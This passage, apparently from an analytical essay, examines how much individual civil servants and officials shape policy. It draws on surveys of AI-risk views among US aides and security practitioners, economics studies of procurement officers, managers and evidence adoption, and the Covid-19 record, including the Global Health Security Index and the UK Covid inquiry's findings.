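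### Why most decisions change nothing

British civil servants who have written about their work give less weight to persuasion. One, with decades of experience in several departments, estimates that ministers follow their civil servants' recommendations more than 95 per cent of the time. The same person estimates that civil servants make 90 per cent of detailed decisions and that 90 per cent of those preserve the status quo. If so, only about 9 in every 100 detailed decisions are changes made by civil servants.

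These figures are impressions, and the first is weaker evidence of civil servants' influence than it seems. Civil servants try to recommend what fits the government's agenda, as this one says, so a minister whose wishes were known may have in effect decided the matter before anyone wrote the advice. A high rate of agreement could mean that civil servants influence ministers, or that they are good at guessing what ministers want.

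The veteran's main point is that good arguments seldom change policy by themselves. Even a minister who accepts the case for a new law probably can't pass one right away, because of the budget, the politics or the practical difficulties. Officials who get things done wait for a chance to offer a small, reasonable step that also advances one of the minister's existing goals, and then build on it. The veteran therefore advises people who hope to change policy to join the civil service instead of campaigning from outside. Another civil servant, who has four years in the job and works on AI and the law, describes meetings where professors with twenty years' experience comment on policies led by people with one or two. The professors' comments tend to inform an approach that the civil servants have already chosen.

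Officials can still make a difference by keeping an existing programme going. If an official persuaded the Treasury to renew the sewage programme's funding, policy would not change, but the programme might otherwise have ended. The epidemiologist says that winning steady funding of this kind is one of the hardest tasks in public health.

The advice to join the civil service may also apply better to Britain than elsewhere. American legislators often attach unrelated provisions to bills, which gives outsiders openings that would be harder to find in Whitehall, as the congressional directive shows. Poorer countries' governments rely more on outside organisations to develop policy.

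### Have the most powerful people discussed the risk?

The head of CeSIA, a French think tank that briefs policymakers on AI, disagrees with the British veteran about outsiders. In *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026), he estimates that most of the world's 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk. He thinks this explains their lack of worry more than considered disagreement does. He would therefore move effort from research to advocacy, and make the same case to officials repeatedly.

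He guesses that at least a third of the policymakers he has met at international forums don't know that serious people consider AI a grave danger. This estimate is not from a survey. He also warns readers that he runs an organisation of the kind he wants funders to support. The British veteran has a similar bias, since both consider the job they already do the most useful.

Some firmer evidence comes from Congress. He reports that 40 members, about 7 per cent of the total, have publicly discussed loss of control or artificial general intelligence (AI about as capable as a person at all kinds of tasks), up from a handful in early 2023. He adds that the number doubles roughly every 5.5 months, but this can't be true of the whole period. At that rate, a count of even one in early 2023 would have grown to more than a hundred by mid-2026.

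Some policymakers may have heard the argument and rejected it. The head of CeSIA reports an objection from the policy analyst Dean Ball, who found after a summit in Delhi that people in global policy circles regarded artificial general intelligence as an American imperialist idea. More meetings would do little to persuade officials who think that, unless they trusted the people making the argument more.

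### What the recent surveys asked

Polls from 2026 cover officials' opinions of AI more than their ability to influence it. According to HillFaith's *HILL STAFF VIEWS*, 86 per cent of congressional aides surveyed thought that government, not private industry, should be the first to regulate AI. That figure is the average of 77 per cent among Republicans' aides and 96 per cent among Democrats'. In the Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026), 57 per cent of aides wanted a mixture of federal and state rules. Views on who should regulate AI therefore haven't divided strictly by party, although the head of CeSIA considers AI policy already partisan. Neither question concerned catastrophe, so an aide who wanted rules only against fake videos would count as a supporter of regulation.

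Lawmakers' worries about AI vary. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Dave Min, 2026) recounts a House subcommittee's discussion in April 2026. One member feared that federal workers were giving chatbots sensitive data, another asked about AI-made pornography using people's likenesses, and a third feared that AI would, on moral grounds, stop American forces from taking lethal action.

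Officials also increasingly consult AI. The consultancy Penta surveyed 2,060 federal policymakers and senior staff, and 27 per cent said that AI informs their view of a topic, up from 17 per cent in 2025. *AI use surges among policymakers* (Hawkins, 2026) notes that this puts AI level with experts and web searches.

*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports the most relevant survey. Between April and July 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, surveyed 111 American national security practitioners, 87 per cent of whom work or have worked for the US government. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligent AI until it is safe, supported the survey. The 350 people invited were found through professional networks and participants' suggestions, so the sample probably overrepresents people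 who already think AI is important. More than 93 per cent of respondents had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, so the results can't be used to test whether most powerful people have ever discussed the subject.

The median respondent put the chance of AI operating outside human control within ten years at 33 per cent, but the middle half of answers ran from 15 to 75 per cent. About a quarter put the chance of AI killing more than 10 million people before 2050 at 10 per cent or higher. The Institute for Security and Technology's summary of *AI and the Future of National Security* reports that 70 per cent of those who answered an optional section thought AI already meaningfully raises the risk of biological weapons or would within two or three years.

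Only 56 people in the survey gave usable answers to both questions. Of these, 61 per cent rated the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they found acceptable. That figure includes 16 per cent who put the risk and their limit in the same range, so 45 per cent, or about 25 people, thought the risk was higher than their limit. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they write that most respondents believe the risk already exceeds their threshold.

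The written answers are more informative about influence. Respondents complained that senior officials lacked technical knowledge, that the government couldn't test AI systems independently, and that there was no process for deciding how to respond to warning signs. Those who had served in government had done so for a median of ten years, and some had been under secretaries or generals. They had plainly had the conversation that the CeSIA head wants policymakers to have, but their institutions still had no way to act on it.

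## Experiments and natural experiments on officials

Officials who describe a success can't know what somebody else would have done in their job, but economists can sometimes find out. In some agencies, people change posts so often that economists can use the records to compare how the same office performs under different officials. They call this a natural experiment because nobody arranged the moves for research. Economists have also run true experiments, in which they give evidence to randomly chosen officials and later check whether those officials act differently from the rest.

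### Separating the person from the office

Suppose a hospital pays more for printer paper than a school does. The hospital's purchasing officer may be bad at the job, or the hospital may be far from any supplier. If the officer moves to the school, and the school's prices then rise while the hospital's fall, the officer was probably the cause.

Best, Hjort and Szakonyi (2023), in *Individuals and Organizations as Sources of State Effectiveness*, made this kind of comparison with 16 million purchases by Russian public bodies from 2011 to 2016. They looked only at electronic auctions for standard goods, where an officer's whole task was to pay as little as possible within the rules. To avoid comparing good boots with bad ones, they used software to sort the purchases into narrow categories by the wording of the contracts. The average officer bought for about five organisations, and the average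 organisation used about five officers. This allowed Best and colleagues to split each price into parts:

*log price = item and circumstances + officer's effect + organisation's effect + everything else*

The circumstances include the quantity, month and region. The officer's effect is whatever persists when the officer moves between organisations, and the organisation's effect is whatever remains there after the officer leaves.

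Organisations switched officers 65,000 times in the data. Best and colleagues graded each officer by the prices that officer had obtained for other organisations, so the prices around a switch didn't affect the grade. When an organisation replaced an officer from the worst quarter with one from the best, its prices fell by 18 per cent on average. They fell at the time of the switch and generally hadn't been falling before it, whereas they might have been if the organisation was already improving. Switches in the opposite direction raised prices by a similar amount. The gains and losses would not have matched if officers did well mainly by finding employers who suited them.

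Best and colleagues attribute 39 per cent of the standard deviation of prices to officers and organisations together, about half to each. The standard deviation measures how far prices typically lie from their average. Most statisticians would use the variance, which is the standard deviation squared, and officers and organisations together account for only about 15 per cent of that. Officers contribute about 4 percentage points and organisations about 7. The rest arises because effective officers tend to work for effective organisations.

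Even so, raising the worst quarter of officers to the 75th percentile of performance would save 4.6 per cent of the procurement budget. Doing this for both officers and organisations would save 12 or 14 per cent (Best and colleagues give both figures), which is at least $10 billion a year. Officers who paid low prices also tended to have fewer delays, cost overruns and disputed contracts, so they weren't saving money by accepting worse service.

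The effective officers attracted more bidders. In a less effective purchase of winter boots for an orphanage in Saratov, the officer disqualified a firm because its application didn't give the height of the boots' soles and heels. Only two bids came in, and the orphanage paid almost the maximum price.

For officials who buy supplies such as boots, these results make 80,000 Hours' guess of a 1 to 10 per cent improvement in spending look reasonable. But the 18 per cent gap is between good and bad officers, and the person who would have been hired instead of a new recruit would probably not have been in the bottom quarter.

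### Managers in Italy and Chile

Fenizia (2022), in *Managers and Productivity in the Public Sector*, used the same idea to study managers in Italy's social security agency, whose offices process claims for pensions, unemployment insurance and other benefits. Fenizia followed managers as they rotated between offices and measured each office's output every quarter from 2011 to 2017. Output was the number of claims processed per worker, with more weight on complex claims.

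A manager one standard deviation better than average, which means better than about five in six colleagues, raised an office's productivity by 10 per cent. Most of the gain came from older workers retiring when a more productive manager took over. Fenizia notes that public managers have few ways to fire, promote or reward anyone, so retirement may be one of the few changes open to them. This suits an office that handles a steady flow of claims, but it might harm a pandemic unit if the people who retire are the only ones who remember the last outbreak.

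Chile introduced competitive recruitment and better pay for the heads of public hospitals. *Managers and Public Hospital Performance* (Muñoz and Otero Ruiz-Tagle, 2025) found that this reduced hospital deaths by 8 per cent, and that a change in the mix of patients doesn't explain the fall. People who had studied management replaced doctors with no management training, and the improvement came from the hospitals that recruited better candidates.

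Italy did roughly the reverse in 2014, when it capped top public salaries. *Salary Caps for Public Managers and Public Sector Performance* (Di Porto, Dustmann and colleagues, 2025) found that the cap made affected managers 10 percentage points more likely to leave for the private sector, and that the most productive were especially likely to go. The productivity of public management fell by about 2 per cent, while the cost of public employment fell by only 0.1 per cent. A cap could do more damage where a government wants people who understand advanced AI, because it has to compete for them with the companies that build it.

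### How officials revise their beliefs

Outsiders can rarely choose who holds an office, but they can tell the person who holds it about research. There is a standard rule for how far new evidence should move somebody's opinion, known as Bayesian updating:

*new estimate = old estimate + k × (study's result − old estimate)*

*k = variance of the old belief ÷ (variance of the old belief + variance of the study's result)*

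Suppose an official expects a programme to raise school attendance by 3 points, and a study finds 5. If the official's belief and the study are equally uncertain, k is a half and the new estimate should be 4. If the study's variance is four times that of the belief, k is a fifth and the new estimate should be 3.4.

*How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (Vivalt and Coville 2023) tested how closely people follow this rule. Vivalt and Coville recruited participants at World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank workshops, where 162 of 526 eligible people completed the survey, and from other sources, including the two banks' headquarters. The participants included government officials, aid agency staff and researchers. They assigned probabilities to the possible effects of a development programme before and after seeing new results. Vivalt and Coville randomly varied the size of the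 effects shown and the width of their confidence intervals.

People revised their beliefs more after good news than after bad, and they paid too little attention to how precise a result was. Together these errors could lead them to expect an effect almost 10 per cent larger than a Bayesian with the same starting belief would. They were also overconfident. The range they were 95 per cent sure contained the true effect was 31 per cent narrower than it should have been. Officials knew less about the programmes than researchers did, but started out more optimistic and more certain. Both groups made much the same errors in revising their views. Giving people the sample size instead of a confidence interval helped somewhat.

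*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment with 764 Brazilian municipal officials, most of them mayors, on programmes for young children. Unlike Vivalt and Coville's participants, these officials showed no preference for good news. They could spend lottery tickets for a trip to the United States on learning a study's results, and on average they gave up tickets worth about $36. Those who saw a result moved their beliefs roughly a third of the way towards it, although about a quarter of people didn't change their beliefs at all.

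But the Brazilian officials also gave too little weight to precision. One American study had about 38 times as many participants as another. A Bayesian would have given its result about 38 times as much weight relative to their prior beliefs, but the officials gave it only about five times as much. American education officials may make a different mistake. Nakajima (2021) found that they preferred large studies from places like their own, but cared little whether a study was experimental or observational.

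Training and incentives can apparently make officials' beliefs more accurate, though this is useful only if officials act on those beliefs. Mehmood and colleagues trained policymakers in econometrics, the statistical methods that economists use. Vivalt and Coville count this among several approaches that had "some success" in improving how people revise their beliefs. Research to Action's *Informing civil servants to make better decisions* (2019) reports that giving civil servants in Ethiopia an incentive to gather evidence before making decisions reduced errors in their beliefs.

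### Telling mayors about tax letters

In late 2016, 1,818 newly elected or re-elected Brazilian mayors attended a convention in Brasília. Hjort and colleagues invited 881 of them, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session on raising local tax revenue, and about 38 per cent of those invited came. An instructor presented trials from several countries in which reminder letters made people more likely to pay their taxes. The mayors could ask questions, and they took home a short summary and a description of what makes a letter effective, such as stating the deadline and mentioning fines.

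Interviewers telephoned the municipalities 15 to 24 months later, without knowing which mayors the researchers had invited, and reached somebody in 81 per cent of them. In the group without invitations, 32 per cent of respondents said that their municipality sent reminders. Attending the session raised this share by 10.3 percentage points (standard error 5.3). The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about zero to 21 points, so the true effect could be negligible. Tax officials gave much the same answers as mayors, which makes it less likely that mayors were trying to please the researchers.

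The 10-point increase applies to mayors who attended. Most invited mayors didn't, so every hundred invitations led to only about four more municipalities using the letters. That is still a good result for a 45-minute briefing, but a funder planning a series of them should budget for many invitees not attending.

The research itself may not be what changed the mayors' minds. Their beliefs about the letters did become more accurate, as did those of their tax staff, but Hjort and colleagues accept that a plain recommendation without evidence might have worked as well. The session could also have drawn attention to tax collection in general, although attendance didn't increase the use of financial incentives, another common way to get people to pay.

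### What American cities did with their own results

*Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2023) studied officials whose own cities had run the trials, so they had less reason to doubt that the results applied to them than a mayor in Brazil would with a trial from Peru. Between 2015 and 2019, 30 American cities tested 73 changes to letters, emails and other messages with the Behavioural Insights Team, which helps governments test small changes like these. In one trial, a city simplified the letter it sent to people with unpaid traffic fines. City staff helped to design the messages and received a short report on the results. On average, the changes raised the share of people who did what the city wanted by 1.9 percentage points, from a base of about 15 per cent.

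Starting in March 2021, DellaVigna and colleagues spent a year asking every department what it had done since its trial. Cities had adopted the new version after 20 of the 73 trials, or 27 per cent.

| Kind of trial | Share adopted |
|---|---|
| Result zero or negative | 25% |
| Result positive but not statistically significant | 25% |
| Result positive and statistically significant | 30% |
| Original city contact had left | 19% |
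| Original city contact still there | 33% |
| City sent the message for the first time in the trial | 12% |
| City already sent a version of the message | 67% |

The quality of the evidence made little difference. Whether the city had already been sending the message mattered most. Before publishing the results, DellaVigna and colleagues asked 118 people, mostly researchers and staff of similar teams, to predict them. On average, the forecasters expected existing messages to have an advantage of 11 percentage points, but the actual advantage was 55.

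An existing letter already has a budget, a date and someone assigned to send it, so improving it means changing a few sentences. When a city created a letter for the trial, it usually sent nothing afterwards. Postage doesn't explain the gap in adoption, which was about the same for online messages. The gap also doesn't seem to come from better-run cities having more existing letters, since it was just as wide between trials in the same city. DellaVigna and colleagues can't rule out every other difference between the two groups of trials, but organisational inertia is the most convincing explanation.

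Cities responded to evidence when inertia was not an obstacle. In the 21 trials of existing messages, they adopted 90 per cent of the changes with statistically significant benefits and 45 per cent of the others. This small sample suggests that officials can use good evidence when acting on it takes little extra work. Across all the trials, the cities achieved an average improvement of 0.89 points, compared with the 2.7 points they would have achieved by adopting every change that had a positive effect.

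DellaVigna and colleagues also asked officials what would help them adopt successful messages. The most popular answer was for senior decision-makers to make adoption a priority. Stronger evidence and simple reminders came last.

The same pattern may appear elsewhere. Projects funded by USAID were about three times as likely to spread widely if they used existing distribution networks, though those projects may also have been cheaper. When DellaVigna and colleagues reanalysed the Brazilian data, the session seemed far more persuasive to municipalities that already sent tax letters, but another model fitted the data about as well.

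### From tax letters to pandemics and AI

None of these officials was trying to prevent a catastrophe. Hjort said in a Columbia Business School announcement that he hoped the Brazilian finding would hold more generally and help in future pandemics. But tax letters are an unusually easy test, because they cost little, a mayor can soon see whether they bring in money, and few people organise against them. An official who restricts a dangerous kind of experiment may never learn whether the restriction prevented anything, and some of the biologists affected will object. Companies and campaigners will lobby over the details of any law on AI.

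Hjort and colleagues warn that a change of belief may not lead as readily to policies that are costly, technically demanding or politically sensitive. The American cities had dealt with legal and political objections before their trials began, and they still adopted only about a quarter of the changes. A 45-minute briefing probably would not raise the chance of a new law on AI by anything like 10 percentage points. Controversy does help by bringing an issue to the attention of senior people, which city staff said they needed, but experiments on reminder letters cannot measure how much this helps.

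The measured gaps between individual officials don't carry over to catastrophic risks either. Best and colleagues used an average of 45 observations around each switch to tell good purchasing officers from bad ones. Someone who works on pandemic preparedness may see only one severe pandemic in a career. Two such people could differ in ability far more than the Russian officers do, and no record would show which was better. Experience may also help less. The Russian officers who had run more auctions paid lower prices, but they found out within weeks how each auction had gone.

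Nobody can run a trial of a measure against human extinction, so officials rely on models, arguments and a few past events. The people in Vivalt and Coville's experiments were overconfident even when given a clear estimate and a confidence interval. They would probably be at least as overconfident with the far vaguer estimates of existential risk.

The same rule can have very different effects depending on who applies it, and this finding plausibly carries over to other kinds of rules. Russia gave domestic manufacturers an advantage in some auctions by paying sellers of foreign goods only 85 per cent of their bid. Best and colleagues estimate that this reduced prices by 12 per cent when the least effective quarter of buyers ran the auctions, but by only 0.7 per cent when the most effective quarter did. Ineffective buyers had been attracting few bidders, and the rule encouraged more local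 firms to compete. That mechanism is specific to auctions, but the effect of a law regulating biology laboratories will also depend on its inspectors, and an estimate that assumes they are all equally capable could be badly wrong.

The finding that existing routines matter is the most likely to apply, because any new programme needs staff, money and a place in somebody's working week. The hypothetical British sewage programme would have a better chance if water companies already collected samples for another purpose and the health agency only had to pay for sequencing. This agrees with the veteran British civil servant's advice to offer ministers a small step that serves an existing goal. A one-year pilot with its own temporary team would be easier for a charity to fund and publicise, but it might end with the grant even if it found a new virus. Having a permanent department run the pilot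 from the start would help. Keeping the same civil servant in charge might also help, though the difference staff turnover made in the American cities was small enough to have been chance.

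## What Covid-19 shows about national governments

Covid-19 can show how governments behave in a catastrophe, because nearly every government in the world faced the same new virus within a few months in early 2020. Comparisons of how many people died in different countries suggest that official preparations made little difference, but public inquiries that questioned the people in charge suggest that a few decisions mattered a great deal.

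### How widely death rates varied

A country that tested few people recorded few Covid deaths, however many it had. Karlinsky and Kobak (2021), in *Tracking excess mortality across countries during the COVID-19 pandemic*, therefore collected figures for deaths from all causes in 103 countries and territories, which allowed them to calculate excess deaths:

*excess deaths = deaths from all causes − deaths expected without the pandemic*

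Researchers estimate the expected number of deaths from the numbers in earlier years. For instance, *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) fitted a straight line to each country's deaths from 2015 to 2019 and extended it to 2024. Excess deaths include people who died of Covid without being tested, and people who died of something else because the hospitals were full. The total can be negative if lockdowns prevent more deaths from influenza than Covid causes.

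*The World Mortality Dataset*, an early version of Karlinsky and Kobak's work, estimated that the United States had 580,000 excess deaths by 21 February 2021, or about 176 per 100,000 people. Australia had 4,500 fewer deaths than expected, or about 18 fewer per 100,000. If the United States had matched Australia's rate, it would have had some 640,000 fewer deaths in roughly the first year of the pandemic, before vaccines could do much.

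Both countries are rich, so wealth doesn't explain this gap. It is also much wider than the usual gap between richer and poorer countries. *Global Excess Mortality during COVID-19 Pandemic*, a 2022 review that pooled 20 studies, found 76 excess deaths per 100,000 people in high-income countries and 150 in upper-middle-income ones. *Saving millions of lives but some resources squandered* cites estimates by *The Economist* in which Russia and Mexico had more excess deaths per head than the United States.

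The 640,000 is a rough upper limit on how many lives the United States could have saved in that period by governing as Australia did. The real figure must be lower, because Australia is an island and its people may have behaved differently whatever their government told them. Governments acting together might have saved more than 640,000, because even Australia had to keep out a virus that other countries had let spread.

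### A league table of preparedness

In October 2019 two American organisations, the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, published the Global Health Security Index. It scores 195 countries from 0 to 100 on how well they can prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks, on their health systems and on their compliance with international norms. A sixth category, "risk environment", covers broader conditions such as inequality, government effectiveness and public confidence in government. The United States came first and Britain second.

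*The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* found that countries with higher index scores tended to report more deaths per million in the first half of 2020, with a correlation of 0.31. (A correlation of 1 is a perfect match, 0 is none, and −1 is a perfect match in the opposite direction.) But Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, found that in Britain and the larger countries of the European Union, the correlation was 0.52 early on, had vanished by the end of 2020 and was −0.55 by July 2021. The early figures may have mostly reflected how much air travel and testing countries had.

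The most ambitious test was published in the *Lancet*. *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland et al., 2022) covered 177 countries up to the end of September 2021. It examined infections per person separately from the fatality rate, the share of infected people who died, because a government might be good at stopping the virus but bad at treating patients, or the reverse. The researchers adjusted infections for season, altitude, income, population density and likely past exposure to related viruses, and the fatality rate for age, body weight, smoking, illness and several other factors. They then compared the remaining differences between countries with 28 national characteristics, one at a time.

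Infections and fatality had no meaningful association with the index, the World Health Organization's evaluations of countries' readiness, or measures of health care such as hospital beds. Burundi, the Philippines and the Dominican Republic had low preparedness scores but did well on both outcomes.

Infections were lower in countries where people trusted the government, and lower still where they trusted one another. Bollyky and colleagues calculated that the world might have had 13 per cent fewer infections if every country had at least Denmark's level of trust in government, and 40 per cent fewer if every country had at least Denmark's level of trust between people.

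Both figures rest on the assumption that trust caused the difference, which Bollyky and colleagues say their study can't establish. Low trust between people is associated with inequality and corruption, which could themselves spread disease, for instance by forcing sick people to go to work. Some of the trust surveys also took place during the pandemic, so some governments may have earned trust by handling it well. Even if trust is the cause, it's unclear what an official should do about it. Bollyky and colleagues point to Liberia, where youth leaders, pastors and imams visited households to look for Ebola cases. That is a practical measure, but a much smaller change than raising trust in a distrustful country to Denmark's level.

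### The reanalysis

Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, reached the opposite conclusion about the index. They used excess deaths in 183 countries in 2020 and 2021, and adjusted for age with a ratio:

*mortality ratio = excess deaths ÷ deaths expected if each age group had died at the American rate*

Suppose a country would have had 30,000 deaths if its people had died at the American rate at each age. If it actually had 15,000, its ratio is 0.5. This makes it possible to compare Japan, which has many old people, with Zambia, which has few.

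Before Ledesma and colleagues adjusted for age, the correlation between preparedness and excess deaths was 0.11, meaning that better-prepared countries tended to have slightly more excess deaths. After the adjustment it was −0.39, so the preparedness index accounts for about 15 per cent of the variation between countries. When they also adjusted for income, each additional 5 points on the index was associated with a mortality ratio 0.21 lower, a reduction of about an eighth from the world average of 1.79.

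The parts of the index varied a great deal in how closely they matched deaths:

| Part of the index | Correlation with age-adjusted excess deaths |
|---|---|
| Government effectiveness | −0.60 |
| Capacity of clinics, hospitals and care centres | −0.41 |
| Public confidence in government | −0.37 |
| Emergency preparedness and response planning | −0.27 |
| Exercising response plans | −0.12 |
| Emergency response operation | −0.03 |

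Because Ledesma and colleagues tested 57 measures, they counted a result as significant only if its p-value was below 0.0009, a stricter threshold than usual. With income included, the overall index has a p-value of 0.0015, so it misses that threshold. The measures that pass all belong to the risk environment category, except for whether a country has cross-border agreements on health emergencies.

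Several of the researchers worked for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, and two had helped write the index. They had a reason to hope it worked, though this doesn't make them wrong.

### Why the two studies disagree

Bollyky and colleagues removed the effect of income first, then looked for an effect of preparedness in what remained. Rich countries tend to be better prepared, so this method attributes any shared effect to income alone. Ledesma and colleagues estimated the effects of income and preparedness together, which separates them more fairly. The *Lancet* study also had to estimate infections, which are harder to count than deaths. Random errors in those estimates could hide a modest effect of preparedness.

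The larger problem is that the result depends on whose estimates of deaths are used. Both studies used those of the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, an American research centre. When Ledesma and colleagues used excess deaths estimated by the World Health Organization or *The Economist* instead, the overall index no longer showed an association, and only its risk environment category did. They respond that those estimates depend more on reported Covid deaths, and that less prepared countries miss more of these. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* (Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues, 2024) supports the second point. But where a country keeps poor death records, the Institute estimates deaths partly from other facts about the country. If those facts are correlated with preparedness, some of the association may come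 from the Institute's model.

Jang and colleagues avoided most of this by using only the 59 countries with complete monthly death records. Across all 59, countries with higher scores had fewer excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. Among the advanced economies alone, or the emerging ones alone, the association was not statistically significant in most years. The simplest explanation is that the index mostly identifies rich, well-run countries, although splitting a small sample also makes any effect harder to detect. A health minister in a rich country would therefore probably not prevent many deaths by writing another plan to raise its score.

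Geography complicates all these studies. Boyd, Baker and Wilson, in *The Global Health Security Index*, analysed islands separately and found 59 excess deaths per 100,000 people on islands, compared with 193 elsewhere. The index did not predict excess deaths on islands. Outside islands, a place with 100 excess deaths per 100,000 would be expected to have about 27 fewer if its score were 10 points higher, after allowing for income and corruption. This is the best result for the index so far, though the death figures come from the same family of estimates that Ledesma and colleagues used.

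Being an island may have helped mainly by making it practical to close the border, but a government still had to decide to close it. Britain, which Boyd and colleagues count as an island, could have closed its border as New Zealand did, but didn't.

### What the British inquiry found about preparations

Britain set up a public inquiry under Heather Hallett, a retired judge. It can demand documents and question ministers and officials under oath, so it can find out how they made decisions, which comparing death rates cannot do. But it covers only one country, and it looks at those decisions with hindsight, after everybody knew which warnings had been right.

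Hallett's first report, in July 2024, covered 2009 to early 2020. According to VaccineNation's *UK Covid 19 inquiry demands fundamental change*, Hallett concluded that the UK was "ill prepared", although people had assumed that it was among the best-prepared countries in the world. Starmer (2024), who had become prime minister two weeks earlier, told Parliament that Hallett blamed planning and policy in all four nations, along with poor public services and ill health. The government's pandemic strategy dated from 2011 and was written for influenza.

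The UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) recommended a much simpler system for civil emergencies, a national pandemic exercise at least every three years, and an independent statutory body to oversee preparation. The independent body resembles Ord's auditing institute. In the country comparisons, whether a country had practised its plans had almost no relation to how many people died. This is weak evidence against holding exercises, which may still be worthwhile, because the index doesn't distinguish exercises that test plans thoroughly from those that don't.

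Hallett gave the four governments six months to respond. The Cabinet Office's *UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommendations* (2025) lists the proposals and links to an online dashboard of progress on them. Public tracking could stop the proposals from lapsing if people keep checking the dashboard.

### Locking down a week late

The second report, in November 2025, covered political decisions from January 2020 to May 2022. The Inquiry's announcement, *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025), described the four governments' response as often "too little, too late". The Inquiry concluded that lockdowns undoubtedly saved lives, but became inevitable only because of what the governments had done and failed to do. According to the BBC's *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths*, Hallett thought Britain might have avoided a lockdown if it had introduced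 voluntary distancing and isolation before 16 March 2020.

The most widely reported number in the second report is a model's estimate that a compulsory lockdown on 16 March 2020, instead of 23 March, would have led to about 23,000 fewer deaths in England by 1 July, according to the British Medical Association's *23,000 COVID deaths could have been avoided with earlier lockdown, inquiry finds*. That is 48 per cent of the deaths in the first wave, and a tenth of the 230,000 deaths that the association gives for the whole pandemic in the United Kingdom.

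If a lockdown stops an epidemic from growing, starting it a week earlier prevents that week's growth. A 48 per cent reduction therefore implies that infections would have grown during the week by a factor of 1 ÷ 0.52, or about 1.9. Early in March they were doubling every three or four days, a rate that would have roughly quadrupled them in a week. The slower growth is plausible if many people were already staying at home after the government advised them to on 16 March.

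Any estimate like this has to assume that an earlier order would have reduced contact between people as much as the real one did. Perhaps it would have reduced contact less, because few people on 16 March knew anyone who had died, and some might have ignored the police. The estimate also counts deaths only up to 1 July, so it leaves out the effects on the much larger wave that winter. If an earlier lockdown had led ministers to lift restrictions earlier too, it might have postponed some of the deaths instead of preventing them. The true number could therefore be higher or lower than 23,000, but only very unusual assumptions would imply that a week's delay did no harm while infections were growing so fast.

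### Ministers, civil servants and scientists

Responsibility for the delay is harder to assign than the press coverage suggests. Politicians were clearly responsible for some failures. Garden Court North's *Covid-19 Inquiry's Module 2 Report finds "inexcusable" mistakes* quotes Hallett's view that weak restrictions and Boris Johnson's "oscillation" let the virus keep spreading and led to a four-week lockdown. By then Johnson had the experience of the spring to draw on. Matt Hancock, the health secretary, assured Downing Street that his department was managing the crisis well, but this proved unjustified. Garden Court North's barristers represented bereaved families at the Inquiry, so they had reason to choose the most damning passages. The BMA also reports criticism of a "toxic and chaotic culture" at the centre of government.

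However, the scientific advisers share the blame for the response in March 2020. Two House of Commons committees concluded in October 2021 that the slow, gradual approach was a deliberate policy that official scientific advisers proposed and ministers adopted. Hallett's 2024 report found that, before the pandemic, advisers had too little freedom to dissent and suffered from groupthink, and that ministers didn't challenge them enough. Planners had assumed that nobody could stop a pandemic from spreading, so they had hardly considered how to do it.

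Civil servants were responsible for much of the preparation for a pandemic, including the emergency plans and stores of equipment. Their failures are less visible than a prime minister's because they happened over years and under several governments, and because some failures, such as letting a stock of masks expire, can happen without anyone making a decision.

Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had different leaders from different parties during the pandemic. *Covid Inquiry* (Dunton, 2025) reports that they and the UK government all failed to appreciate the scale of the threat in early 2020. This suggests that the failure came from the advice and planning they shared rather than from Johnson's character. The four cases are not fully independent, however, since Hallett also found that the other three governments relied too much on the UK government to lead, and only the UK government could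 borrow the money to pay people to stay at home.

### The reports of 2026

Four more reports appeared in 2026. The March report, on health care, drew on 93 witnesses and 300,000 pages of evidence. Hospitals had entered the pandemic short of beds and staff, and according to The Irish Times' *UK's NHS 'teetered on brink of collapse' during Covid pandemic, inquiry finds* (2026), they only just coped. Early guidance on infection control wrongly assumed that the virus spread by physical contact and not through the air. The slogan telling people to stay at home and protect the health service may also have discouraged some people having heart attacks from going to hospital.

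The report on procurement followed in July. According to UKNIP's *Covid Inquiry finds billions wasted on PPE as NHS entered pandemic unprepared*, the report's main finding is that nearly £10 billion of the £14.9 billion spent on protective equipment was wasted. The wasted money would have paid for the hypothetical sewage programme for 250 years. Only about a third of the face masks in England's emergency stockpile were usable when the pandemic began, and Scotland had no stock of the respirator masks that hospital staff most needed. So the government bought in a panic, at the same time as every other government. It gave priority to suppliers recommended by politicians and senior officials. Hallett thought this system inherently unfair, but found no evidence of corruption by ministers or officials in awarding the contracts.

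The October report found that governments treated care homes as an afterthought at the start of the pandemic. *What we learned from Covid Inquiry report on social care* (Marsden, 2026) adds that Hancock's claim to have thrown a "protective ring" around them was unfounded, and that the restrictions on visitors did immense harm. Care homes had many different owners and little influence in Whitehall. Officials could have foreseen the risk to them, but managing it was nobody's main job.

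April's report on vaccines was much more favourable. In *UK COVID-19 inquiry Report*, the blogger biologyphenom, who is critical of the vaccines, quotes Hallett as calling the programmes "a great success".

### Vaccines in eleven months

In the United States, the success began in April 2020, when two officials proposed a crash vaccine programme. Peter Marks was a career civil servant who oversaw vaccines at the Food and Drug Administration, and Robert Kadlec was the president's appointee for preparedness and response at the health department. Alex Azar, the health secretary, backed their proposal, and President Trump announced it as Operation Warp Speed in May. Moncef Slaoui, who had run vaccine research at the drug company GSK, led the scientific side, and Gustave Perna, an army general, ran logistics.

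Normally a company waits for a vaccine's trial results before building the capacity to make it in bulk. This avoids wasting money on a failure, but it takes years. Warp Speed paid for factories and doses while the trials were still running. It supported six vaccines of three types, on the assumption that some would fail. The budget started at about $10 billion and rose to around $18 billion, or roughly $55 per American.

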